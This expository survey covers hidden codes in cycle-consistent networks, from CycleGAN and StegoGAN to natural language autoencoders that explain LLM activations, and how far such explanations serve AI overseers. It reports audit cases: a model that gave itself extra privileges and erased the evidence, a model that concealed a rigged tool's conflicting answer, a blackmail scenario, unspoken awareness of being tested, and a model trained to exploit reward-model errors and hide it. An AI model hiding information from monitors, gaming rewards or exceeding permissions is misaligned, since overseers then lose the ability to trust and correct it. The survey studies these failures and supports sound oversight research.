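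Noise limits how much information a code can carry, but spreading each bit over many values makes it easier to recover. On the aerial photographs, the training noise had a standard deviation of about 8 brightness levels. Suppose G encodes one bit by moving 1,600 values up or down by one level in a fixed pattern. If F compares those values with the pattern and averages the result, the noise's standard deviation falls to 8/√1,600 = 0.2 levels, while the signal stays at 1 level, five times larger. In principle, a map with 196,608 values can then hold about 120 reliable bits, which is far too few to restore a photograph but more than enough to convey an image's class.

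Removing faint patterns can also move the information into the visible image. In one street scene, CycleGAN labeled a car as partly building and partly tree, but still reconstructed the car perfectly from hidden information. With the guess discriminator, a green and white truck became a region of "vegetation" next to a region of "building", and F turned these into something resembling the truck. The training images contained no such truck, so the labels may have been an ordinary mistake. Still, F could use the "vegetation" label to paint the truck green, whereas a person reading the label would expect a tree.

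Hidden information can also arise without a mismatch between the two types of image. Bashkirova and colleagues translated images of one computer-generated actor into another who performed the same actions against the same background, so no information needed to be lost. CycleGAN's reconstructions were still about six times as sensitive to noise as those of a version trained with noise. This is weaker evidence of a code than the reappearance of roof dots, because an ordinary network can also be sensitive to noise, but training with noise also reduced the translation's squared error from 32.5 to 22.2.

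### Giving the hidden information its own channel

Chu and colleagues also suggested giving the map a fourth channel beyond its three colors, where G could store the missing details instead of hiding them. *StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) developed a related idea to prevent a different error. Maps contain place names that aerial photographs lack. When a network turns photographs into maps, the map discriminator favors maps with names, so the generator invents some. When the network turns a map into a photograph and back, it has to restore the real names, so the generator hides them in the photograph.

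StegoGAN handles a map's round trip in four steps:

1. The first half of the map-to-photograph generator turns the map into internal features.
2. A small additional network gives each feature a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that it has no counterpart in photographs.
3. The second half of the generator draws the photograph without the features that scored high.
4. The other generator receives the photograph, with faint noise added to destroy any pattern in its pixels, together with the features set aside. It reconstructs the map from both.

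A penalty keeps the set-aside part small. During training, the generator for the other direction receives features set aside from a real map, so it does not have to invent names. It also learns to produce a matching map without those features, which is how people use it after training.

On maps from the French mapping agency, 66.1% of the pixels in StegoGAN's output were within 2 brightness levels of the real map, compared with 15.1% for CycleGAN. When Wu and colleagues allowed a difference of 5 levels, CycleGAN's figure rose to 57.6%, similar to most of the other methods they tested. So more than 40% of CycleGAN's pixels were off by 2 to 5 levels. A hidden pattern as faint as the one Chu and colleagues found would cause errors this small, but so would a slight error in overall color.

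Invented content has more serious consequences in medicine. Wu and colleagues trained the methods to turn one type of brain scan into another. All the training scans of the first type were healthy, while 60% of those of the second type showed tumors. When they then translated scans of healthy brains, a tumor detector marked about 22 of every 10,000 pixels as tumor in CycleGAN's output and about 1 of every 10,000 in StegoGAN's. These scores measure false content in the translated images, not how much hidden information remains in them.

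The separate channel shows only roughly which parts of an image the translation cannot express. In the version of StegoGAN used for the main results, the set-aside regions covered 81% of the place-name pixels, but only about 26% of their area was text, and the rest included rivers and highways. Splitting the generator at its deepest point raised the share of text to 60%, but the regions then covered only 60% of the place-name pixels and the maps became less accurate. Without the penalty on the channel's size, the network could send everything through the channel, and the quality of the generated maps collapsed.

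### Wrong labels for cell nuclei

Hidden information can do practical harm when someone uses the translated images as data. Training a network to find cell nuclei in microscope images requires many images on which experts have outlined each nucleus. In *Focus on Content not Noise*, Utz, Weise and colleagues avoided this work by drawing random ellipses as artificial outlines and using CycleGAN to turn them into realistic microscope images. The outlines could then serve as labels for the images.

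In a severe case, the generated image showed a single nucleus, yet the second generator recovered nearly all the original outlines from it. The discriminator did not penalize the missing nuclei, since a microscope image with few nuclei looks as realistic as one with many. But a network trained on this image learns to predict nuclei where none are visible.

Utz and colleagues removed the hidden pattern with a filter that discards the finest half of the detail in each generated image before the second generator receives it. They compared this with adding noise and with a denoising network. For each method, they trained a separate network on the generated images, using the outlines that the second generator had recovered as labels, and tested it on real images. The table shows results on a varied collection of nuclei, where a detected nucleus counted as correct only if it closely matched the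 true outline. F1 combines precision, the share of detections that were correct, with recall, the share of real nuclei found. All figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 49.9 | 40.2 | 43.3 |
| With filter | 85.6 | 55.6 | 67.4 |
| With noise | 67.7 | 35.5 | 44.5 |
| With denoising network | 77.3 | 52.4 | 62.4 |

Noise removed the code, as far as the researchers could tell by eye, but F1 scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 36 points. The noise probably made training less stable. On a more uniform collection, where CycleGAN hid less information, the filter had a smaller advantage over plain CycleGAN (85.7% against 77.3%).

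Even with the filter, the generated images still lacked some nuclei from the original outlines, but the recovered outlines now lacked them too, so images and labels agreed. The generators could still hide a code in the detail that remains after filtering, because they can adapt to the filter during training and even a filtered image has thousands of adjustable components. Utz and colleagues saw no sign of such a code, and the better results on real microscope images suggest that any code that remained did little harm.

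### Explainers that use cycle consistency

Some explainers use CycleGAN's design to generate counterfactual images. The design suits medicine because it does not need matching images of the same patient with and without a disease, which *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out are rarely available. A plain CycleGAN can turn healthy X-rays into diseased ones, but it learns how the two collections of images differ and receives no information about any classifier.

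Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, added the classifier to the loss. They had trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. For a healthy X-ray x and an X-ray y with signs of pneumonia, the new term is

average of ‖C(G(x)) − (0, 1)‖² + average of ‖C(F(y)) − (1, 0)‖²

where C gives the classifier's probabilities for "healthy" and "pneumonia". The term is zero when the classifier is certain that each translated image belongs to the opposite class. On 2,972 test images, 94.7% of the translated X-rays changed the classifier's prediction, compared with 37.8% for plain CycleGAN.

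That increase shows that the new term works, but not how. The classifier is frozen, so the generators could lower the term by adding an artifact instead of a visible sign of disease. Among X-rays labeled healthy, 99.8% of the translations changed the prediction, although the classifier was only 91.7% accurate on real X-rays. Mertes and colleagues offer a harmless explanation for such high rates. They trained the generators to exaggerate the relevant features so that people without medical training could see them.

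X-rays have the same imbalance as photographs and maps. Pneumonia appears as cloudy areas in the lungs, and a translation that clears the lungs removes any visible trace of where those areas were. The cycle loss still requires the reverse translation to restore them in the same places. Because the two generators train together, they could learn a hidden code that stores those locations in the cleared image.

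Such a code would undermine the reason for using a cycle loss in an explainer. *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), which also uses a cycle loss, states that the loss encourages changes only to attributes specific to the target class. But if hidden information allows the second generator to restore the original, the first can also alter the ribs or the outline of the heart with little increase in the loss. A person comparing the two X-rays might then conclude that the classifier had used those features. The faint pattern is also part of the classifier's input, so it could contribute to the new prediction.

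Mertes and colleagues inspected the images and found that the main structure of the lungs stayed the same while the cloudiness changed. They do not report a test for hidden signals. An easy test would be to translate an X-ray with pneumonia into a healthy one and then back again. If a lung that looks clear regains its cloudy areas in exactly the original places, the information was hidden in the healthy image. Compressing that image before translating it back should then disrupt the recovery. Running the classifier on the compressed image would also show whether its new answer depends on faint detail.

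In a user study, 118 people, nearly all without medical experience, saw 12 X-rays with explanations and had to predict the classifier's answer for each. The classifier was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw counterfactuals did much better than those who saw maps of important regions from two common methods, and more of them correctly described cloudiness as the deciding feature. This is good evidence that people understood the counterfactuals, but weaker evidence that the counterfactuals were faithful to the classifier, because the direction of the change reveals the answer. If the counterfactual clears the lungs, the classifier must have predicted pneumonia, whatever features it used.

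Later explainers have kept the cycle loss. Mindlin, Schilling and Cimiano proposed ABC-GAN, which combines this loss with a classifier term and restricts changes to regions that a gradient-based map marks as important. If the rest of the image stays identical, a hidden code has less space, but it can still occupy the marked regions. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (Murtaza, 2026) uses cycle-consistent networks to show all the visible signs of a disease instead of the few that a classifier needs, and tests this approach on tuberculosis and brain tumor images.

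People cannot always check such images by eye. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) compares real and counterfactual microscope images of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. A network can use these images to identify which chemical messenger a synapse releases, but human experts cannot. An expert who sees a change therefore cannot judge whether it is a real biological feature or a pattern that only the networks use.

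## Text explanations trained to be decoded by another network

Text seems safer than an image as an explanation, because anyone can read it and it has no pixels that could hide a faint pattern. In May 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced a method that works like CycleGAN with English text in place of the map. One language model turns an activation into text, and a second is trained alongside it to rebuild the activation from that text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and applies it to three Claude models.

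### From activation to text and back

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer holds one activation per token. A natural language autoencoder uses three copies of the same model. The explained model stays frozen, and the other two make the round trip:

1. The explained model reads a passage. The program records its activation h at one token, in a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, and scales it to length 1.
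2. The verbalizer, a full copy of the model, receives a prompt that asks for a description of a vector. The activation takes the place of one token in this prompt, and the verbalizer writes a text z of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, a copy that ends at the layer h came from, reads the text. A learned linear map, plus a constant, turns its activation at the last token into the reconstruction ĥ.

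The loss is the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. The fidelity score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always guessing h̄ gave an average squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructions gave 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7.

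The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, because no gradient passes through its choice of words. It writes several texts for each activation, and training makes those with the lowest reconstruction error more likely. Both models update at every step, so they can adapt to each other.

Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design, called a Consistency Lens, in 2023. Chalnev independently arrived at nearly the same method in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, an interim report on the small open model Qwen3-8B. The reconstructions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original activations. This isn't directly comparable to an FVE of 0.8, because even a constant guess scores well on cosine similarity if all activations point partly the same way. In a more informative retrieval test with 1,000 candidate activations,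 the one closest to the reconstruction was the right one 95.7% of the time.

### The warm start and the penalty

An untrained copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a token, because it was never trained on such input. Training therefore begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the beginnings of many documents and writes a short analysis of each. The verbalizer learns to write the analysis from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the analysis. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with each gain taking longer than the last.

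Claude writes these analyses without access to the activations. It is prompted to say which features a language model would use to predict the next words, and what that model must be "thinking about" at the end of the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. They used mainly ordinary documents for this stage rather than conversations with an assistant, hoping to give Claude less of a character to second-guess, but they did not study the effect carefully. The style of Claude's analyses persists through all later training.

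During joint training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer V close to V₀, its state after the warm start:

β · average over texts z written by V of log( V(z | h) / V₀(z | h) )

Here V(z | h) is the probability that the verbalizer writes z for the activation h, and β is the penalty's weight. The average is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In the common objective, the text is the explanation e, the reconstructor is the decoder, and this penalty is the regularizer.

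The penalty is effective against gibberish. If V₀ would write some odd string only once in a million texts, the penalty for always writing it is β log 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8β. But suppose V₀ writes "big" and "large" equally often, and V learns to write "large" for legal documents and "big" for everything else. The penalty for this code is only β log 2 ≈ 0.69β. V would incur the same penalty for learning to write "dog" instead of "cat" when the passage is about a dog, if V₀ wrote each word half the time. The penalty depends only on how much the probabilities change, so it discourages a code no more than an equally large correction.

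### What the loss leaves open

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. It uses this definition because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check the text directly. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that the loss does not require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation.

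In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE continued to rise. The two models had developed a hidden code, so the team introduced the warm start.

A readable text can also lower the loss without explaining anything. The reconstructor is a modified copy of the explained model, so a text that repeated the original passage would put the reconstructor in nearly the same state as the explained model. Such a text would teach nothing to a person who already has the passage. The Claude autoencoders can't copy everything, because their texts have fewer than 500 tokens and the passages are longer, but they sometimes quote whole sentences.

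In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave a verbalizer the activations of 12 consecutive tokens instead of one. Its texts copied an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the passage, compared with 2.8 for the standard design. They also trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the passage and no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64, against about 0.8 for the autoencoder with 12 activations. Quoting the passage is therefore enough to get most of a good score, although the 12-activation autoencoder did not do noticeably worse on most of their other tests.

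Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, express the general problem as a difference between identifying a state and describing it. A successful reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation. It doesn't show that the text is a correct account of what the activation does. (A mathematical version of this argument relabels the texts so that the loss stays the same while their meanings change.)

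In Chalnev's results, the text for one activation described Sarah giving away marbles, when the word problem was about Alice giving apples to Bob. Most texts like this were still specific enough to identify the right activation among 1,000. The texts also left out information. For sums with two-digit answers, they never contained the exact answer and got its first digit right only about half the time, whereas a simple linear classifier could read that digit from the same activations without error. So a fact's absence from the text is poor evidence that the activation lacks it.

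The verbalizer can also make the opposite error. It is a complete language model, so if it can infer the original problem from the activation, it can solve the problem itself and write a result that the model being explained had not reached.

### Tests for hidden codes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by changing the texts and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Compressing a CycleGAN map tests for hidden codes in the same way. A change that preserves the meaning should lower the FVE only slightly if the information is in the meaning, but sharply if it is in details of the wording.

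Paraphrasing the texts, translating them into French and shuffling their bullet points each caused only a small drop in FVE, and the drops did not grow as training went on. This is good evidence that the autoencoders did not depend much on particular words, spellings or the order of the points.

Rewriting the text to make it coherent did much more damage, as did summarizing it in two or three sentences. The resulting losses may also have grown late in training. The researchers don't regard this as clear evidence of a code, because both changes remove information. That is a convincing explanation for the summaries. The coherence result is harder to interpret, because the rewriting removed statements that contradicted each other. If those statements helped the reconstructor, it was using something that a sensible reader would discard. But two contradictory statements may express uncertainty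 between two possibilities, which a reader could learn to recognize. Deleting the same number of statements at random would be a useful comparison.

Other evidence suggests that the reconstructor does use ordinary meanings. When asked to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The text for the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and so on, reconstructed activations from the original and edited texts, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the addition was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and about half the time it used "mouse" or "house" as the rhyme instead. The word "mouse" therefore had roughly its normal meaning for the reconstructor. Replacing the model's activation with the one reconstructed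 from the edited text had no such effect on Opus 4.6, so the reconstruction was far from a full substitute.

The team also had a separate language model, the grader, read the texts and try to recover facts that the researchers already knew. The grader's results improved on all five tasks during training, although one score for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%. A code known only to the reconstructor could not have produced this improvement.

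None of these tests can rule out a code based on which content the explanation includes. Suppose the verbalizer mentions a list of seven items whenever the activation comes from a legal document, whether or not the document contains a list. A paraphrase or a French translation keeps the seven items, so the reconstructor can still use them as a sign of a legal document, but a reader learns something false when the document has no such list.

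An average score can also miss a hidden code in the wording, even when the code conveys the feature an investigator most needs to know about. If that feature accounts for 0.1% of the variation in the activations, a paraphrase that destroys the code lowers the FVE by only about 0.001.

Before joint training begins, every training run produces a reconstructor that has learned only from Claude's analyses. Testing this reconstructor on the final verbalizer's texts would also take little extra work, and it would show how much the later gains depend on co-adaptation. The earlier version might score lower simply because it is a weaker model, so the comparison should also include texts from the verbalizer's earlier stages.

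Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that reinforcement learning would probably produce a hidden code if it continued long enough, although they have not observed one in their warm-started runs. The writing already gets steadily worse during training, because nothing in the reward is designed to preserve its quality. The standard reward uses the logarithm of the error. In informal experiments, removing the logarithm slowed training but gave clearly better and more coherent writing at the same FVE.

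One suggested defense is to paraphrase every text during training, ideally with several unrelated language models, before the reconstructor receives it. Kantamneni said it would be reasonable to explore adding such changes to the training. Like noise in CycleGAN, paraphrasing would make codes hidden in the wording unreliable, but it would not disrupt codes in the content and might encourage them. It would also make the paraphrase test less useful, because the two models would have been trained to pass it.

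### Starting from false statements

The warm start keeps the text readable but doesn't ensure that it is true. Later in 2026, other researchers tested whether joint training would correct a bad warm start. They used Anthropic's published code and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and changed only the analyses that Claude wrote for the warm start.

In the simplest variant, every analysis contained the same added sentence: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to end every text with it. Joint training removed the sentence completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps. In another variant, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the analyses, for instance by comparing a list of shops to the city's merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9% of the texts still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did. At the end, 2 of 1,000 texts mentioned it,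 without affection, in phrases such as "Carthage College".

For the main experiment, Claude had to make every statement false. One passage advertised a workshop on arpilleras, Latin American textile pictures. In its analysis, Claude placed their origin in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages and invented a list of four required materials. After the autoencoder was trained, Claude Opus 4.8 split its texts for 1,000 new passages into separate statements and scored each from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The researchers call a true statement about the passage "plausible", because no one knows whether it is also true of the model's internal processing. The table compares this autoencoder with one trained normally.

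| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE of the reconstructor after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after joint training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible statements after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder with the false start ended with nearly the same reconstruction score as the normal autoencoder, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Training made its texts only slightly more accurate and made the normal autoencoder's texts considerably less accurate.

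The three variants together show that joint training removes text that doesn't help the reconstructor, whether it is true or false. A sentence that is the same in every text carries no information about the activation, and removing it frees space within the 150-token limit for something useful. A false statement that varies with the passage may carry a lot of information, so the loss doesn't favor removing it.

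There are two plausible explanations for why false texts can work so well. One is that a few accurate details are enough. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and that word is particularly useful because the activation belongs to it. *Some observations about NLA explanations* reports a test of this on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. The texts in that test have three paragraphs, the last of which is about the final token. Deleting this paragraph greatly increased the error, while deleting the other two had little effect. In the same report, activations at whole words were easy to reconstruct and those at spaces and punctuation were hard, perhaps because a word already reveals much of what the model is processing.

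The study of the false start had a similar result, with an autoencoder trained on only the last paragraph of each analysis reaching an FVE of 0.67, close to the 0.70 for the full version. Much of the remaining text may be there mainly because the warm start included it. In other experiments, with Qwen3-8B, a small penalty on length shortened the texts by about 40% and lowered the FVE by only 0.015.

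The other account is that the false statements act as a hidden code. Claude probably invents different falsehoods for a cooking recipe than for a court record, and the reconstructor can learn which falsehoods go with which kind of passage. This account has some support too. On Gemma, replacing paragraphs with ones from an unrelated text was consistently worse than deleting them, so the reconstructor does use their content. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that false statements related to the passage contributed more to reconstruction than unrelated ones. The false-start experiment did not separate the two accounts, but keeping the quoted last word and exchanging the false statements between passages could.

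The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, which is small and old by late 2026 standards, and only 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's setup for this model. Even the experiment's normal autoencoder was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, whose statements about the theme of a passage were true 64% of the time. But the Opus autoencoder had a lower FVE, 0.61 against 0.70, so here, too, a better reconstruction score did not mean more accurate texts. The experiment shows that the reconstruction score would barely reveal it if the usual warm start led to false descriptions of a model's reasoning, but it does not show that this happens.

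A quick follow-up tried a third kind of warm start, in which the verbalizer learned to quote the last 64 tokens of the passage. It did this badly, and the round trip initially had an FVE of 0.19, compared with 0.35 for a normal autoencoder at the same stage. After joint training, both reached 0.67. The texts now imitated the passage instead of describing it. For a passage of Aristophanes about learning from one's enemies, the verbalizer wrote a solemn discussion of friendship in the same old-fashioned tone. Descriptions, falsehoods and imitations all led to about the same score, and the warm start determined which of them the verbalizer produced.

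### Training and testing for more than reconstruction

The reconstruction score can't show whether a text is useful, so Bazzani and Mossing built tests with known answers. They used Qwen3-8B and trained each version of the autoencoder three times.

Some tests covered facts that a model may register but can't report reliably: the age of a blog's author, the period when a book was written and the native language of an essay's author. Qwen3-8B had to name the right group under 32 different wordings of the question. For almost every wording, it was more accurate when reading the autoencoder's texts than the original document. Qwen had not trained with the verbalizer for this task, so the ordinary meaning of the texts must have contained evidence, though the verbalizer may have drawn some of the conclusions itself. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 could infer the facts far more accurately from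 the documents alone.

In another test, a black square marked the right option in the first 30 multiple-choice questions and a wrong option in the last. If Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge had to decide from the text whether the square had caused the error. The researchers knew whether it had because they had also asked the question without the misleading square. A further test gave Qwen office tasks that it could not complete and checked whether the texts showed that it had made up the missing information. The office-task results varied too much between training runs to allow comparisons between autoencoders.

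Bazzani and Mossing made four changes to the method:

- The verbalizer receives activations from 28 layers instead of one. It then detected more of the concepts that the researchers had inserted at an early layer, and more of the secret words that some versions of Qwen had learned to conceal.
- It also receives a learned weighted average of the activations at earlier tokens, which helped it identify when a book was written.
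- During a short final phase of 50 steps, a language model rewards true statements and penalizes false ones. This reward accounts for about half of the variation in the total.
- The autoencoder trains partly on activations averaged over as many as 256 tokens, so that a long document needs fewer texts.

A version with the first three changes did better than the standard one on most tests, but not on those involving the author's age or the misleading square. The activations may contain little information about either, especially about how the model would have answered without the square.

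The reward for truth directly addresses the gap in the loss, and it made statements about the passage substantially more accurate. However, the reward had to be brief, because when it applied throughout training, the verbalizer avoided errors by becoming vague. For a passage about a Korean language event at Cornell, the standard text wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The text from the autoencoder with the longer reward mentioned only a "likely university setting".

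The reward also has no direct effect on the statements that are hardest to check, those about the model's inner state. The judge is told to neither reward nor penalize them, because the passage can't confirm or refute them. Training for accuracy on checkable facts might make the verbalizer more careful in general, but the experiments do not test that. The training might also make the verbalizer's other statements more persuasive without making them more reliable.

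Longer training was no substitute for these changes. All the test scores rose during the first 100 steps. After that, the autoencoders kept improving at reconstruction and at finding secret words and inserted concepts, but got worse at identifying when a book was written and at naming the method used to answer a math problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information of little value to the reconstructor gradually drops out of the text. Because the text is limited to 150 tokens, a detail that would help a person can be displaced by anything that reduces the error slightly more.

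## What optimized explanations can show an overseer

People who oversee AI systems can use an optimized explanation to suggest a hypothesis about a model, which they then check in some other way, or to certify that the model is safe. They can tolerate many wrong hypotheses, because each one wastes only the effort of checking it. Certifying safety depends mainly on finding nothing alarming in the explanations, as should be the case for a safe model.

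Suppose 1% of models have a hidden goal, and an explainer's output mentions one for 30% of the models that have it and 1% of those that don't. A mention then raises the probability of a hidden goal to 23%, which easily justifies an investigation. If the output doesn't mention one, the probability falls only to 0.7%.

Natural language autoencoders offer the best evidence on both uses, because Anthropic has relied on them when auditing its own models before release.

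### Hypotheses that led somewhere

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the autoencoder's texts for a conversation in which the model had switched to Russian. The texts referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, an obvious cue, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced vodka with champagne. They then counted language names in the texts for five conversations in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The texts mentioned the right language well before each switch, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

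The model seemed fixated on the user's supposed native language, so the researchers suspected a fault in the training data, perhaps that someone had translated prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. They later found such training examples. This confirmation is unusually clean because the examples exist whether or not the explanations were accurate. Only retraining the model without these examples could prove that they caused the language switches.

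In another case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the texts, it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that result. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this account. The texts also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive anyone. This conclusion is weaker than the rest because it depends on the texts not mentioning deception earlier.

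Later audits used the texts to interpret motives. Bazzani and Mossing describe an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that found a way to give itself extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The texts described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. But the transcript already showed what the model had done, and a verbalizer that recognized those actions in the activation could have guessed the motive, just as a reader of the transcript might.

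### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A safety test is less informative if the model recognizes it as a test. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer will replace it and that the engineer is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but text from an autoencoder described "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

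Nobody can observe whether the model believed this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken such a belief and checked whether the texts changed too. For each transcript, they generated texts for 50 random tokens of the model's response. They counted the transcript as aware if a grading model found a reference to being tested in any of the 50. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 texts. The researchers made three comparisons:

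- They compared 16 evaluations with real use. Among 50 real coding conversations, the grader flagged two, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test.
- They added a direction to the model's activations that separates prompts announcing a test from matched prompts that don't. On all six evaluations they tried, pushing toward this direction raised the share of flagged transcripts and pushing away lowered it.
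- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to resemble ordinary requests. The share fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

The texts therefore reflect something that differs between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld object that this need not be a belief, because an activation that encoded only how artificial a prompt looks would respond to the same changes. Their objection applies less to the second comparison, because its direction came from prompts that differed in an explicit statement about testing. But adding that direction may simply have put the topic of testing into the activation, and the verbalizer's texts may reflect only that.

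The percentages themselves mean little, because each transcript has 50 texts, and a grader that wrongly flagged one text in a thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts. The method also missed cases on the blackmail test, where the model wrote about its suspicion more often than the texts revealed it. Sampling 50 random tokens from a response of several thousand can easily miss a short passage, but even the texts for tokens right beside the written suspicion did not mention it. An overseer can't conclude from texts that don't mention suspicion that a model is unaware of a test.

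### Finding a planted goal

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a model whose hidden behavior was already known. Other researchers had trained this version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Its training data included invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 of these errors, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model then learned to act on 47 of them.

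An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the audited model had learned that its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. When the agent could use the autoencoder and talk to the model, it could do this without access to the training data. In a typical success, it got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found texts that linked the habit to known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few learned features, did not reliably help.

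The autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agent found. It also gave no advantage when the agent could search the documents from the first stage of training, since a search for "reward model" found the Oxford study almost immediately.

The choice of layer also affected the result. The researchers used a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. When autoencoders were trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the network, the usual position for the Claude models, their explanations often mentioned individual biases but never reward models. An auditor without the earlier work might have chosen the later layer and missed the root cause.

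### Which claims to believe

The texts contain many false claims about the passage the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary documents and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim against the document. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. Training can also make the problem worse. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026), the study with the false warm start, even the normally started autoencoder's statements became less plausible during joint training.

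Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, the generated texts named the right dynasty but also cited a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred across tokens were more reliable too. When the researchers generated texts for the last ten tokens of each document, true claims in the final token's text were more likely than false ones to appear in the texts for earlier tokens.

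Both patterns plausibly arise because a model needs the theme of a passage to predict almost every next word, but may need a particular name at only a few tokens. Most of its activations should therefore encode the theme, while many may not encode the name. When the name is missing, the verbalizer has to invent one, and it may invent a different one each time. If it picked from 20 equally likely names, two texts would give the same name only 5% of the time. However, a claim can also recur because the verbalizer habitually writes it, like the sentence about Carthage that ended every text after one of Zhang and Turner's warm starts.

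The reconstruction score is only a weak guide to whether an individual claim is true. On average, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was noisy. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in texts from a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. The test is insensitive (in one control it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time), so the actual share is probably higher. Even so, an overseer can't use the score to sort true details from false ones.

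### Why no reconstruction score is enough

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved that this weakness does not depend on how good the score is. Let V be the verbalizer and R the reconstructor. Let σ be a relabeling, a fixed rule that replaces every possible text with a different one and can be reversed. For example, σ could swap "trademark" and "copyright" wherever they occur. Now change the verbalizer so that it applies σ to everything it writes, and change the reconstructor so that it first reverses σ. For any activation h, the round trip gives

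R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The reconstruction is the same, and so is every score that depends only on the original activation and its reconstruction. But someone who reads the explanation for a trademark dispute would now wrongly conclude that the model was processing a copyright dispute. A monitor (a person or model that reads the explanations to judge the explained model) does well only if it gives words the same meanings as the autoencoder does, which no reconstruction score can guarantee.

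The proof doesn't show that training produces such relabelings. The verbalizer writes ordinary English after the warm start, and the penalty keeps it close to that, so better reconstruction could still accompany better explanations among the autoencoders people actually train. Denamganaï therefore measured directly what monitors could learn from the texts.

### Picking the true account

The test used 96 real chatbot conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma 3 12B, and each model was paired with its released autoencoder. A language model wrote short, true accounts of each conversation, such as what the user had asked for. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims. A monitor's score was the share of false versions it ranked below the true account, with ties counting as half.

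Some rivals may sound wrong even to a monitor that knows nothing about the conversation. To correct for this, Denamganaï also gave each monitor the evidence from a different conversation and used the resulting score as a floor:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

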